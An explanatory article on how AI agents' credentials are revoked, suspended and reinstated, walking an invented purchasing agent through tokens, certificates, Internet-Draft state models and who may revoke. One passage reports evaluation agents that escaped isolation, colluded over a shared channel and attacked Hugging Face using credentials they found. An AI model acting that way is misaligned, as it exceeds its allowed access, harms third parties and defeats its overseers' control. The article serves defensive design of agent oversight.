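# Revoking, Suspending and Reinstating an AI Agent's Credentials

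## What an AI agent's credential is and how it carries authority

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by acting on other computer systems. It may query a database, place an order or run code. Those systems generally require a credential before they respond. A credential is signed data, such as a certificate or a token, that the agent presents to show who it is or what it may do. An agent's authority is what it may do and on whose behalf.

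Someone eventually needs to withdraw an agent's credential, whether because the agent misbehaves, a thief copies its key, the project ends, or an operator wants to pause the agent briefly and read the logs. Revocation withdraws a credential permanently. Suspension withdraws it with the intention of restoring it, and reinstatement ends the suspension. Re-issuance replaces one credential with another, often under a new key. Certificate authorities have done these things for websites, and employers for staff accounts, for decades.

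Giving credentials to AI agents is a newer practice, and most of the rules specific to agents are unsettled. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposed applying existing identity standards to agents and listed how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys among the open questions. In October 2026 NIST followed with ten design principles, under which every agent has its own accountable identity and access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten. Neither document is law. Some of the most detailed designs are Internet-Drafts, working documents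 that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardizes internet protocols. A draft lapses after six months unless its author renews it.

### A purchasing agent

The example used throughout is an invented manufacturing firm that runs an agent to buy parts. The firm registered the agent with a registrar, an outside company that signs agents' certificates and keeps the official record of each agent. Any body that signs credentials is an issuer, so a registrar is also an issuer. The record contains the agent identifier, a lasting name used to track the agent's actions and status. It also lists the firm as the owner, the party answerable for the agent.

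The agent uses its certificate to get short-lived tokens from a second issuer, the firm's own token server. One token lets it pay invoices of up to $5,000 through an outside payment service, and another lets it read and update the firm's supplier database. The payment service and the database are relying parties, since each decides whether to accept the agent's credential. Each sits behind a gateway, a checkpoint that allows or refuses each call.

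The purchasing agent has created a sub-agent that collects price quotes, and it sends draft contracts to a specialist agent that checks their terms. The specialist has its own certificate and also works for the legal department. Every Thursday night, the purchasing agent queues Friday's payments.

### Keys, certificates and tokens

An agent proves its identity with a key pair, two linked values that software generates together. The agent's software keeps the private key secret, but anyone may have the public key. The software uses the private key to produce a signature for a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the matching private key signed the message, and the check fails if even one character has changed. When the agent connects to a service, it signs data that is fresh for that connection, so an eavesdropper can't reuse an old signature.

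A certificate is a statement, signed by an issuer, that a public key belongs to a named holder until a certain date. The relying party needs it because proving possession of a key does not show whose key it is. The relying party keeps a list of issuers it trusts, verifies the issuer's signature on the certificate, and then has the agent prove that it holds the private key. Websites have long used certificates in a standard format, X.509. *AGTP Agent Certificate Extension* (Hood, 2026) proposes adding fields to that format for the agent identifier, the owner and a list of permitted actions, and recommends that certificates last at most 90 days. It is an individual draft intended only for informational status, so it would not become an internet standard even if it were published.

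Under Hood's proposal, the gateway reads the list of permitted actions once, when the connection opens, and refuses any later request that declares a permission outside the list. This check adds little overhead because the gateway does not need to contact the issuer or open the request's contents. But it covers only the declared permission, so the service behind the gateway still has to confirm that the contents match.

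An access token is a shorter-lived credential for a particular service. Under OAuth 2.0, a widely adopted standard, a token server establishes who is asking and on whose behalf, then issues a token that specifies which actions are permitted and when it expires. Booth and colleagues note that the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to outside tools, uses OAuth as its primary method of authorizing agents.

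Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo warn in *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 NIST blog post, that static API keys (fixed secret strings that give access to a service) and bearer tokens do not prove identity, and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. One remedy is to tie the token to a key pair, so that the agent must also prove it has the private key. A thief who copies only the token then cannot use it. On September 15, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

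How quickly a withdrawal of authority takes effect depends on how the gateway checks the token. The payment token in the example is self-contained. The firm's token server signed it, so the payment gateway can verify the signature, expiry time and spending limit without contacting the server. This check is fast and works even when the token server is down, but it can't detect that the firm has withdrawn the agent's authority. If the server issues a ten-minute token at 9:00 and the firm withdraws the agent's authority at 9:02, the gateway will accept the token until 9:10 unless it receives notice of the withdrawal some other way. Those eight minutes are an exposure window, the time between the decision to withdraw authority and the moment every gateway refuses the agent.

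The database token is a random string with no readable contents. On each call, the database gateway sends it to the token server, which reports whether the token is still active and what it allows. OAuth has an adopted standard for this check, called token introspection. A withdrawal at 9:02 takes effect at the next call. However, the check adds an exchange of messages to every call, and the agent loses access to the database whenever the token server is unreachable. Operators can reduce the number of exchanges by having the gateway remember each reply for a minute, but a withdrawal can then take up to a minute to take effect.

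A certificate resembles the self-contained token in this respect, except that it may have weeks left to run.

### Identifier, key and authority

An agent's identifier, the key that currently proves it, and the authority attached to it can each change while the others stay the same. Anyone who has to withdraw or restore a credential therefore needs to distinguish between the three, even though people often speak of them together as the agent's identity.

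*Agent Transfer Protocol (AGTP)* (Hood, 2026), the protocol to which the certificate draft belongs, derives an agent's identifier from a hash of its founding record, a fixed-length digest that changes if anything in the record changes. Earlier versions of the certificate draft derived the identifier from the agent's public key, so a new key would have meant a new identifier, with the agent's history left under the old one. Successive certificates for the same agent must now carry the same identifier but may carry different public keys, and gateways must not treat a change of key as evidence of a different agent.

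An attacker might present a properly signed certificate that carries another agent's identifier. To guard against this, Hood would have the relying party fetch the founding record, recompute its hash, compare the hash with the identifier and verify the issuer's signature on the record. If the relying party cannot complete this check, the certificate still secures the connection but is not evidence of who is answerable.

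*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is calling, from authorization, which determines whether the caller may do what it asks. The database gateway can authenticate the purchasing agent and still refuse to let it delete a supplier. Likewise, the firm can cut the agent's payment limit from $5,000 to $500 in the next token without changing its key or name.

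Hood's certificate blurs this distinction because the list of permitted actions is inside the signed document. Editing the list invalidates the signature, so to change it the issuer must revoke the certificate and sign a new one. A revoked certificate is therefore weak evidence of wrongdoing, since the owner may only have changed the agent's duties. Combining a stable identity record with short-lived, narrow authority avoids most of this problem. Surapani and colleagues consider that the strongest pattern, though they allow that other designs may suit other settings.

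The owner also differs from the person the agent is acting for. The firm owns the purchasing agent, but the agent may place a given order for one plant manager. Hood puts the owner in the certificate and leaves the person behind each request to a separate credential. An investigator needs to know both the owner and that person. The chain of accountability is the checkable record that links an action to an agent, its successive keys, whoever authorised it and its owner.

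### Delegation

Delegation means giving an agent part of one's own authority. The firm delegates buying to the purchasing agent, which delegates the collection of quotes to its sub-agent. The sub-agent should get less authority than its parent has, so the purchasing agent asks the token server for a separate token that lets the sub-agent read prices for an hour and change nothing. Some token formats, such as macaroons, let the holder add restrictions to a token without asking the server, then pass it on.

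In practice, information about the user and the task is often lost when one agent delegates work to another. Surapani and colleagues describe a typical failure, in which the first agent summarizes the user's task, the sub-agent receives only part of it, and the sub-agent then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the running program but not the user. The tool can verify the program but cannot identify the user whose request it is serving. Ordinary OAuth permissions do not help much, because a permission such as "read files" does not specify why the files are being read or when the task is over.

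An agent can also work without holding the service's credential. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes designs in which a custodian keeps the credential, validates the agent's grant and carries out the operation the grant allows. To stop such an agent, the firm only has to make the custodian refuse its requests.

The specialist agent is a harder case because it holds grants from two departments. If purchasing withdraws its grant, the agent's work for legal should continue. *ResidualAuth* (2026) illustrates the general problem with a data export that an agent schedules before the organization revokes the grant to that agent's manager. The export must not run if it depended entirely on that grant, but it remains authorized if an independent grant survives. Before the revocation, the two cases can look the same if one checks only which agents can reach which others through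 delegation. So a system that stores current permissions, but not who granted them to whom, may be unable to determine what a revocation should stop.

### Why an agent is harder to stop than a departing employee

When an engineer leaves a company, it collects the laptop and badge, and IT disables most of the logins from one screen. Help Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?*, an opinion piece from the compliance-software vendor Sprinto, applies the same checklist to agents. An agent may share a token with two other automations, so nobody knows which permissions they can safely remove. It may also have work pending, such as a job scheduled to run days later or a task that a second agent is now finishing. Sprinto sells a product for this problem, but its suggested test is sensible: record when the agent's identity was disabled and when anything last acted under it.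 If the second time is later, the agent is still at work. If the firm revoked the purchasing agent on Thursday night but forgot the payments queued for Friday, those payments would fail the test. An agent's residual authority is what it can still cause to happen after it has been suspended or revoked.

Delay in revoking a credential can do more harm when the holder is an agent, because agents act faster than people. In the eight minutes after being dismissed, a person might send a few angry emails, while an agent could place hundreds of orders. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that revocation ends an agent's actual authority, but at common law a firm that has held the agent out as authorised stays bound to third parties who deal with the agent in good faith and without notice of the change. An agent that trades with many suppliers at machine speed can make deals with them before any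 ordinary notice reaches them.

Kantara Initiative's *The Digital Identity Risk Universe* (2026), a draft report by a discussion group at a digital-identity non-profit, points out that software can create huge numbers of agents quickly and that some exist only for seconds, so firms must grant and revoke permissions at a pace their systems may not be able to handle. The group expects layers of agents and sub-agents belonging to different parties. It also notes that an agent's model, memory or tools can change while it remains nominally the same agent. The group listed risks without scoring them, so the report offers expert opinion rather than measurement. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that the group's chair, John Fiske, has since added that people can create agents with no standard process for issuing credentials, and has warned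 of orphaned identities and dormant credentials that outlast the agent.

Agents also use credentials that nobody issued to them. Fiske cited an incident in which OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during cybersecurity evaluations. Biometric Update, describing an investigation by the evaluation group METR, reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to run in isolation set up a channel among themselves, and around 700 joined the attack. They found working Hugging Face credentials and shared access information. Revoking an agent's certificate does little to stop it from using credentials issued to others.

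Some owners make the mistake of giving an agent a person's own login, a practice that NIST reports has quickly become common. If the purchasing agent signs in as a human buyer, the firm cannot lock out the agent without locking out the buyer, and it cannot tell from the logs which of them placed an order.

Unlike an employee, an AI agent can be copied. A copy of the purchasing agent that includes its private key can present the same certificate and produce equally valid signatures. A gateway that relies on the certificate and signature cannot distinguish the copy from the original, and revoking the certificate stops both.

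## What revocation, suspension and reinstatement each do

The effect of a revocation or suspension depends first on what is being revoked or suspended. For example, revoking the purchasing agent's certificate does not cancel a payment token the agent obtained a minute earlier or change the agent's entry in the registrar's record.

### What the change applies to

The narrowest revocation cancels a single token. If the firm cancels the purchasing agent's database token, the database gateway refuses the agent's next call, but the agent can still make payments. The agent can then request a replacement from the token server, and it will probably get one unless the firm has also changed the server's rules. Cancelling a token therefore helps when someone has copied it, but does little to stop an agent that is misbehaving.

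Revoking the certificate goes further, because the agent can no longer prove its identity to the token server and so can't get new tokens when its current ones expire. Withdrawing a delegation, such as the purchasing department's grant to the specialist agent, leaves the specialist's certificate valid for its legal work. Suspending or revoking the agent identifier, which the registrar does, has the widest effect. Every service that checks the registrar's record should then refuse the agent, whichever credential it presents.

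In Hood's protocol, an agent's status document has one field for the agent's state and another for its certificate's state, and the two can differ even when nothing is wrong. For example, if the firm decides that the purchasing agent should also book freight, Hood's certificate draft requires a new certificate. The agent must stay active throughout, because the registrar may issue certificates only to active agents.

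The draft lists several other grounds for revoking a certificate: a request from the accountable party, a trust violation, an invalid founding record, and the revocation or planned retirement of the agent itself. The revocation notice has a field for the reason, which a service should read before deciding that the agent is dangerous.

Even a harmless revocation interrupts work, because gateways must end all of the agent's open sessions when they receive the notice. The firm would therefore do better to add the freight permission on a quiet afternoon than while Friday's payments are going out.

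Hood also uses the same terms for smaller targets, which invites mistakes. The SUSPEND command pauses one session, such as a half-finished negotiation with a supplier, and gives the agent a single-use code for resuming it. The agent's registry entry stays active. If the agent calls SUSPEND with the identifier of a contract (an interface it has negotiated with a service), the command ends the contract. To suspend the agent itself, an operator has to call DEACTIVATE.

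### Definitions in existing standards

An issuer can publish a certificate revocation list, a signed list of the serial numbers of certificates that services should no longer accept. RFC 5280, the IETF standard for X.509 certificates, lets the issuer attach a reason to each entry. One reason, certificateHold, marks a suspension. The issuer can later revoke the certificate permanently or release it, in which case the next full list omits it.

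Issuers may also publish shorter lists that contain only the changes since an earlier full list. A certificate's absence from one of these means only that its status hasn't changed, so when an issuer lifts a suspension, it adds an explicit entry with the reason code removeFromCRL. Issuers use the same code for a certificate that expired while it was on the list, so a service that reads the code still has to check the expiry date before it accepts the certificate.

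A released hold does not appear in the current full list. Suppose the purchasing agent signed an order on Saturday, while its certificate was on hold, and the issuer released the hold on Monday. An auditor who checks Tuesday's list will find nothing wrong, and needs an archived copy of Saturday's list to discover the problem.

EU law addresses this more directly in Article 28 of the eIDAS regulation, which covers the qualified certificates for electronic signatures that supervised providers issue to people. A revoked certificate becomes invalid from the moment of revocation, and nobody may reverse its status. Member states may permit temporary suspension if the certificate is invalid throughout the suspension and the provider clearly shows the suspension period in its certificate database and, during that period, the suspended status through its status service. Article 38 has parallel rules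 for the electronic seals of organisations. The purchasing agent's certificate is neither kind, so these rules don't bind its registrar, but a registrar could sensibly copy them.

Public web certificates can't be suspended. The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on rules for these certificates, prohibits suspension in its Baseline Requirements. The reasons are probably practical. Browsers often rely on stored summaries of revoked certificates, so a site wouldn't work everywhere again until the reversal reached every browser. A website can also usually get a new certificate within minutes, so there is little reason to restore the old one. The ban doesn't cover certificates from a private registrar, so an agent's registrar may offer a hold if its relying parties can process one.

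Newer formats give each token a position in a published list and store its status there. In Token Status List, a specification from the IETF's OAuth working group, 0 means valid, 1 means invalid and 2 means suspended. The issuer chooses how many bits to use per token. One bit can hold only 0 or 1, so recording suspensions takes at least two. A status of "valid" does not override the token's own expiry date, so a token that expires while suspended is still expired when the suspension ends.

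Bitstring Status List, a W3C standard for digital credentials, gives each list a purpose, such as revocation, which is irreversible, or suspension, which is reversible. A credential can point to both kinds of list, so the issuer can lift a suspension without changing the revocation list.

All of these standards describe the status of a credential. An agent may hold a dozen credentials from several issuers, so a service has to look elsewhere to find out whether the agent itself is in good standing. The agent-specific drafts are meant to provide that information, but they are still proposals.

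### The AGTP states

Hood's protocol gives each agent identifier one of four states: active, suspended, deprecated or retired (the state that follows revocation). Five commands move an agent between these states.

| Command | New state | What it preserves | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTIVATE | Active | The existing identifier and founding record | Creating an identifier in the same step |
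| DEACTIVATE | Suspended | The identifier and founding record | Requests to the agent until reinstatement |
| REINSTATE | Active | The same identifier and founding record | Bringing back a retired agent |
| REVOKE | Retired | An archived founding record and history | Any return, or reuse of the identifier by another agent |
| DEPRECATE | Deprecated | Service under the same permissions | Nothing immediately, since it announces a later retirement |

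For each change, the server adds a signed event to the agent's history and returns the old state, the new state and a reference to the event. Only REVOKE requires a reason. Hood recommends a reason for DEACTIVATE, REINSTATE and DEPRECATE, and leaves it optional for ACTIVATE. It also recommends recording who gave the order in every case. A server without a signing key still writes the events, but relying parties must treat them as unverified.

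ACTIVATE puts a registered agent into service. If the agent has been in service before, the server records the event as a reinstatement. DEACTIVATE takes the agent out of service, for example during a fraud review or while an operator reads the logs. Anyone who then looks up the agent's identity document gets an error code for temporary unavailability. A retired agent's document returns a different code, meaning it is permanently gone.

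DEACTIVATE does nothing to an agent that is already out of active service. The server returns success with a flag showing that nothing changed, and it writes no second event. This keeps the log uncluttered, but if two departments suspend the same agent for different reasons, the second reason goes unrecorded. Suppose the compliance team suspends a firm's purchasing agent on Monday over a missing approval, and the fraud team orders a suspension on Tuesday over an unfamiliar bank account. The history contains only Monday's reason. When compliance clears the missing approval on Wednesday and calls REINSTATE, the agent returns to work with the fraud question still open. Until the protocol can count separate holds, the firm has to track them itself.

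REINSTATE brings back the same agent under the same identifier, and the server must refuse to reinstate a retired agent. The definition of ACTIVATE doesn't include a similar requirement, although under the definition of REVOKE, a retired agent can return only with a new founding record and a new identifier. An implementer who reads only the ACTIVATE definition could therefore allow a retired agent to be activated under its old identifier.

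Revocation is permanent, whatever the reason. Hood's sample reasons include a detected compromise, a policy violation and a request from the accountable party. An agent revoked for stealing money therefore ends in the same state as one revoked because its project finished on schedule, and only the recorded reason distinguishes them.

DEPRECATE suits a planned replacement. If the firm builds a better purchasing agent, it can deprecate the old one, name the successor and set a deadline for suppliers to switch. After the deadline, the registrar may retire the old agent without further notice. Until then, ACTIVATE or REINSTATE cancels the deprecation, and the server records the cancellation as a separate event.

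The rules for deprecated agents are not fully consistent. Hood's base protocol requires a deprecated agent to keep serving requests with the permissions it had before, but Hood's certificate draft requires the registrar to revoke the agent's certificate and refuse it a new one. The base protocol also requires every component to reject requests carrying the identifier of an agent that isn't active. The two base protocol rules could both hold if a deprecated agent may answer calls from others but not make its own. The purchasing agent spends most of its time making calls, so on that reading deprecation would stop it almost as thoroughly as suspension.

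Read literally, DEACTIVATE doesn't work on a deprecated agent either, because it is already non-active. If the old purchasing agent starts misbehaving during its last month, the firm has to cancel the deprecation and then suspend the agent, or revoke it.

A rule about expired internet domains makes this more serious. The registrar must suspend an organisation's agents within 24 hours of detecting that the domain they are registered under has expired. If nobody renews the domain within 90 days, the suspended agents become deprecated. Hood intends the rule to stop a buyer of the old domain from inheriting the agents' reputation, and it does bar the new owner from taking over their registrations. But deprecated agents are supposed to keep serving, so the rule, followed literally, could put a suspended agent back into service because its domain went unrenewed for 90 days. Retiring these agents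 instead of deprecating them would be safer.

These details come from June 2026 versions of the two drafts. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), a companion draft dated October 30, cites later versions of both, so some of the conflicts may already be resolved. The companion draft's list of unfinished work still includes the procedure for withdrawing an agent's verified status when its owner loses control of the domain.

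### The OpenA2A states

*OpenA2A Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Fane, 2026), another individual Internet-Draft, proposes six states. An agent starts as created, becomes pending while a provider checks its identity, and then becomes verified and active. From there it can become suspended or revoked. The provider may return a suspended agent to active service, but never a revoked one.

Fane specifies different triggers for suspension and revocation. Policy violations, manual action and "drift" can trigger suspension. An agent drifts when it departs from its registration or its usual behaviour, for instance by connecting to a tool server that its owner never declared. Confirmed compromise or decommissioning triggers revocation. The provider can also revoke a single capability, such as permission to process payments, without changing the agent's state. Hood's certificate draft requires a new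 certificate to revoke a single capability.

OpenA2A has no deprecated state, so an owner who wants to give suppliers notice of a replacement has to do it outside the protocol. But this also avoids uncertainty about whether a deprecated agent still works.

Fane requires a weaker record of reactivation than AGTP does. The provider must log each suspension and revocation with a reason, an actor and a time, but Fane has no equivalent requirement for reactivation. The draft's list of standard log events includes suspension and revocation but not the end of a suspension. The list is open-ended, so a provider can and should add that event. Otherwise, an investigator might see that the purchasing agent was suspended on Thursday and placed an order on Monday, but not who reactivated it.

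A suspension in OpenA2A also works only if somebody checks for it. Under Fane's rules, a relying party verifies an agent by checking its signature, its registered key, the freshness of the exchange, a single-use number and the identity provider that issued the challenge. The rules don't include a check of the agent's state. A suspended agent still has its private key, so it can pass these checks if the provider keeps issuing challenges for it. An implementer should make the provider stop issuing challenges for an agent as soon as it suspends that agent.

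### What comes back after reinstatement

Reinstating the agent identifier makes the agent eligible to work again. Whether the agent can do anything depends on its certificate, tokens and delegations. Neither Hood nor Fane gives a general rule for reviving tokens or delegations that predate a suspension.

In the purchasing agent example, a monitor reports at 10 p.m. on Thursday, November 5, that the agent has tried to pay an unfamiliar account. The registrar suspends the agent's identifier at the firm's request, and the firm's token server stops issuing tokens to the agent. By Monday the firm has found that the account belongs to a real supplier that recently changed banks, so the registrar reinstates the identifier.

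The payment token lasted ten minutes, so it expired on Thursday night. The sub-agent's one-hour token for reading prices has expired too. Reinstatement can't extend either token, so both agents have to request new ones. A token with a very short lifetime will rarely still be valid when a suspension ends. In Hood's protocol, for example, a governance token authorises a single action, can't be used twice and expires after 30 seconds by default.

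Now suppose the database token was valid for a week. The token server can keep the token but report it as inactive during the suspension, in which case the same token works again on Monday. Or it can cancel the token on Thursday, and the agent will need a new one. Both designs stop the agent over the weekend and differ only when the suspension ends, so a firm that hasn't tested reinstatement may not know which one it has.

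A self-contained token with a week's lifetime is worse, because a gateway that was not notified of the suspension would have accepted it all weekend. Even a gateway that put the agent on a temporary block list will accept the token again once the agent is removed from the list.

The case for cancelling old tokens is strongest when the firm suspected theft. If a thief copied the database token on Wednesday, reviving it on Monday revives the thief's copy as well. The investigation may have cleared the agent without showing that nobody else holds its credentials. But if the firm cancels every token, an agent connected to 60 services may need 60 new ones before it can resume work. It is reasonable to let unexpired tokens work again after a ten-minute pause to read logs, if there is no sign of intrusion. Hood's sample reasons distinguish an operator's pause from a fraud review but don't include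 a rule for handling tokens in each case, so the firm would have to write one.

Hood does not list suspension among the events that require a certificate's revocation, so the purchasing agent's certificate normally remains valid over the weekend. A longer suspension can outlast the certificate. For example, a certificate issued on September 1 with the recommended maximum life of 90 days expires on November 30. Hood recommends starting renewal after 80 percent of that period, around November 12. An agent suspended on November 5 can't renew, because the registrar must reject certificate requests from suspended agents. If the investigation lasts until December 4, the reinstated agent will have an active identifier but no valid certificate. It must then get a new certificate, for either its existing key or a new key, before it can reconnect.

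The firm also has to decide what happens to a suspended agent's delegations. The purchasing agent had authorised the specialist agent to check draft contracts. If the firm's server stores that grant but ignores it while the purchasing agent is suspended, the grant takes effect again automatically on Monday. This is convenient, but the specialist may have acquired new tools or a new operator in the meantime, and nobody will have reviewed the arrangement. If the server deletes the grant, the purchasing agent has to delegate again, which forces a review of what the specialist still needs.

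Work still queued when the suspension began can cause more trouble than old tokens. The purchasing agent had queued Friday's payments on Thursday night. If the queue held them over the weekend, they may go out as soon as the agent is active again. By then the accounts staff may have paid the urgent invoices by hand, in which case those suppliers would be paid twice. The firm should empty or review the queue before it asks for reinstatement.

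An agent can also return with less access than it had. Fane's protocol gives each agent a trust score between 0 and 1, and an agent needs at least 0.90 to be eligible for operations such as financial transactions. The first detected drift lowers the score by 5 percent. If the purchasing agent had a score of 0.92 and a drift alert led to its suspension, it returns with about 0.87. It is active again, but a service that follows Fane's levels could let it update the supplier database and refuse its payments. Under Fane's protocol, reactivation doesn't automatically restore the score, even if the alert was false. The score can recover as the provider recalculates it, but until then the owner may have trouble understanding why an active agent can't make payments.

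Reinstatement isn't retroactive either, so a purchase order that a service refused on Saturday stays refused. It also doesn't establish that the agent did nothing wrong. Hood suggests recording reasons such as "fraud-review-cleared", but a registrar can legitimately reinstate an agent without giving one, and a cautious supplier may want to ask why.

### Choosing when the facts are unclear

On Thursday night the firm didn't know whether the purchasing agent had been hijacked. Revoking or suspending its credentials would have stopped the agent, assuming every gateway received the change, but the two have different consequences if the firm is wrong about the hijacking.

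If the firm has the identifier revoked and the alert proves false, nobody can undo the decision. Under Hood's rules, the agent needs a new founding record and a new identifier. Suppliers that had approved the old identifier have to approve the new one, and the agent's history stays under the old one. If the firm has the identifier suspended and the agent really was hijacked, the danger is that someone later reinstates it, such as an employee who assumes the problem is over or an attacker who has gained access to the account that controls reinstatement.

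A rough way to choose between revocation and suspension is to compare their expected losses. Let *p* be the probability that the agent is compromised beyond repair, *L* the loss from having to rebuild a good identity, *q* the probability that someone wrongly reinstates a compromised agent, and *D* the damage it would then do. The expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L* for revocation and *pqD* for suspension, so revocation has the lower expected loss when *p* is greater than *L* / (*L* + *qD*).

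Suppose, using invented figures, that rebuilding an agent's identity would cost the firm $40,000 and reinstating a compromised agent would do $500,000 of damage. If careful controls keep the chance of reinstating a compromised agent at 2 percent, the firm should revoke only when it is more than 80 percent sure of a compromise. If poor controls raise that chance to 20 percent, the threshold falls to about 29 percent. Good control over reinstatement therefore makes suspension the better first response. The case for suspension is stronger than this calculation suggests, because the firm can still revoke a suspended agent if the evidence gets worse, but it can't reverse a revocation.

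The firm can often avoid an all-or-nothing choice by having the registrar suspend the identifier and revoke the certificate, while the firm itself cancels every token. A stolen key then stays useless even if someone reinstates the identifier by mistake, and the agent's name and history survive. Recovery takes little extra work. After a successful review, the registrar can reinstate the identifier and then issue a certificate for a new key, in that order because Hood's draft doesn't allow a suspended agent to receive a certificate. This approach protects against a thief with a copied key, but it is less useful against a fault in the agent's own software, because a new certificate would let the faulty agent resume working.

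A suspension also needs an end date. Hood provides an optional deadline after which a paused session expires, but DEACTIVATE has no such field. Without a deadline, an agent can stay suspended for years, and the people who knew why may leave the firm. When the firm orders a suspension, it should name someone to review it by a set date. If that date passes without a decision, extending the suspension for a short, fixed period is safer than automatic reinstatement, which would return an unexamined agent to service. Once the owner has confirmed that it no longer needs the agent, the registrar should revoke the identifier so that nobody can switch it back on.

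## Who may revoke, suspend or reinstate an agent

On the night of the suspected hijacking, the firm could cancel the purchasing agent's tokens by itself because it runs the token server. To suspend the agent's identifier, the firm had to ask the registrar. A supplier that had received fraudulent orders could do neither, but it could stop accepting the agent's orders.

No adopted standard specifies who may revoke, suspend or reinstate an AI agent's credentials, and the proposals differ widely. Older rules for certificates, domain names and payment cards already settle some of the questions the proposals leave open.

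### The registrar

*AGTP* (Hood, 2026) requires servers to restrict who can change an agent's state and defines two modes for doing so. One of them, "open" mode, lets any caller suspend, reinstate or retire any agent on the server. The paper prohibits this mode in production but lets software ship with it as the default. If an administrator forgets to change the setting, any caller could retire every agent on the server, and retirement is irreversible.

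In "genesis_issuer" mode, only the registrar that signed an agent's founding record may change the agent's state. The founding record contains the registrar's public key, which the server hashes to get a 64-character fingerprint. To suspend the agent, a caller must present a certificate and prove that it holds the matching private key. The server then hashes the public key in the caller's certificate and compares the two fingerprints. If they differ, the server refuses the command and logs the failure. If the server has no copy of the founding record, it refuses such commands from every caller.

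This check keeps strangers from disabling an agent, but in this mode the operator also has to get the registrar to send the command, even though Hood expects an operator's decision to be one of the usual reasons for a suspension. If the registrar's staff are off duty overnight, the agent's identifier stays active until morning. A defrauded supplier is in a weaker position than the operator because it isn't the registrar's customer. Hood's authorisation rules set no deadline for the registrar to act and provide no route for complaints.

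Under the CA/Browser Forum's Baseline Requirements for public web certificates, a certificate authority must revoke a certificate within 24 hours of the holder's written request. Anyone may report a problem with a certificate. The person reporting can't revoke it, but the authority must investigate and send a preliminary answer within 24 hours. An owner could ask for similar terms in its contract with an agent registrar.

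The fingerprint check also depends heavily on one key. The registrar signs founding records with it and must use the same key to open connections, so it can't keep the key offline, which is what certificate authorities usually do with their most important keys. Anyone who stole it could retire every agent the registrar had issued under that key, or reinstate agents suspended for fraud. Replacing the key is difficult too, because it is part of the founding record, and any change to that record produces a different agent identifier. If the registrar loses the key or closes down, nobody can suspend its agents in this mode. Hood leaves room for further modes in later versions, and one that let the owner suspend an agent, but not reinstate it, would remove much of the dependence on the registrar.

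A dishonest registrar could suspend an agent to extract a fee, then record that the owner had asked for the suspension. Hood's event log has a field for who gave the order, but the owner doesn't sign the entry. The registrar should therefore have to attach the owner's signed request whenever it records that the owner asked.

### The owner and the users

An agent's owner can stop its software, cancel tokens on the owner's own server and close the accounts the agent uses. Some systems also let the owner change the agent's official record. One example is Clawdentity, a software project for agent identity. According to its documentation, *Revocation Model*, an agent's owner or an administrator can revoke the agent at the registry, and every receiving service should then reject it.

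Owners often prove their right to revoke an agent by logging in to an account, so whoever steals the login can revoke the agent too. An owner can also be absent, as when a bankrupt firm's agent keeps running on a prepaid cloud account and nobody reads the alerts. And an owner may refuse to stop an agent that makes money by harming other people, so the owner can't be the only party able to stop it.

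A user who delegated a task has a narrower power. A plant manager can withdraw the purchasing agent's permission to order on the manager's behalf, while orders for other plants continue. The manager would normally do this by signing in to the token server and cancelling the consent. RFC 7009, the adopted OAuth standard for revoking tokens, doesn't help the manager directly, because the server accepts revocation requests only from the software to which it issued the token. So the manager needs either a cancellation page on the token server or the agent's cooperation. An Internet-Draft, *Authorization revocation* (2026), proposes a separate address for revoking agents, where the request would specify a target, a reason and how the revocation should spread.

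### Parent agents and the organisations behind them

An agent that delegates work should be able to withdraw the permissions it granted. The purchasing agent can end its sub-agent's permission to read prices, but it should not be able to cancel the legal department's grant to the specialist agent.

*Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) proposes a scheme for agents working across institutions in which credentials can be revoked only from higher in the chain of delegation. A central authority keeps the institutions' public keys and can revoke credentials anywhere in the chain, but an agent partway down cannot revoke its parent's. If it could, an attacker who hijacked a sub-agent that collects quotes for a firm could shut down all of the firm's purchasing. The drawback is that when a parent is hijacked, a sub-agent that notices can only report it.

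This scheme depends on the central authority. Fernandez acknowledges that if the authority is unreachable or compromised, it may become impossible to cancel tokens that are still valid. The scheme limits the damage by requiring every token to have an expiry date.

In *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026), each organisation signs the delegations its agents make, and only that organisation can sign their withdrawal. A relying party that already has the organisation's public key can check the signature without asking a central body. When Liu and colleagues replayed 500 recorded runs of agent workflows, their software rejected withdrawals from unauthorised signers.

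Under VERA's rule, nobody can withdraw a delegation if the organisation that made it has disappeared or refuses to act. Liu and colleagues also do not cover organisations that sign conflicting statements, such as telling one supplier that a delegation stands and another that it has ended. Fernandez's central authority can deal with a missing or dishonest organisation, while VERA still works when no central authority is available. The two can be combined so that each organisation can withdraw its own delegations and a registrar can suspend the agent identifier.

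Even a parent agent's power to revoke its own delegations can be dangerous. An attacker who hijacks the purchasing agent can withdraw the specialist agent's grant, which stops the checks on draft contracts. The firm should therefore make the payment gateway require proof of the specialist's approval, so that the purchasing agent can't bypass the checks by withdrawing the grant.

### The agent itself

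An agent can prove its right to give up a credential by signing the request with its private key. ACME, the IETF standard for issuing certificates automatically, accepts a revocation request signed with the certificate's own private key. Someone who finds a leaked key can therefore revoke the certificate immediately without proving who they are. A thief could also revoke it this way, but would usually prefer to keep using the key.

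Holding a key doesn't prove that its owner agrees to a revocation, as a 2018 dispute showed. Trustico, a certificate reseller, asked the certificate authority DigiCert to revoke about 50,000 certificates. DigiCert wanted evidence that the keys had been compromised. Trustico then emailed DigiCert around 23,000 of its customers' private keys, which compromised them. Industry rules required DigiCert to revoke the matching certificates within 24 hours, whether or not the websites' owners agreed.

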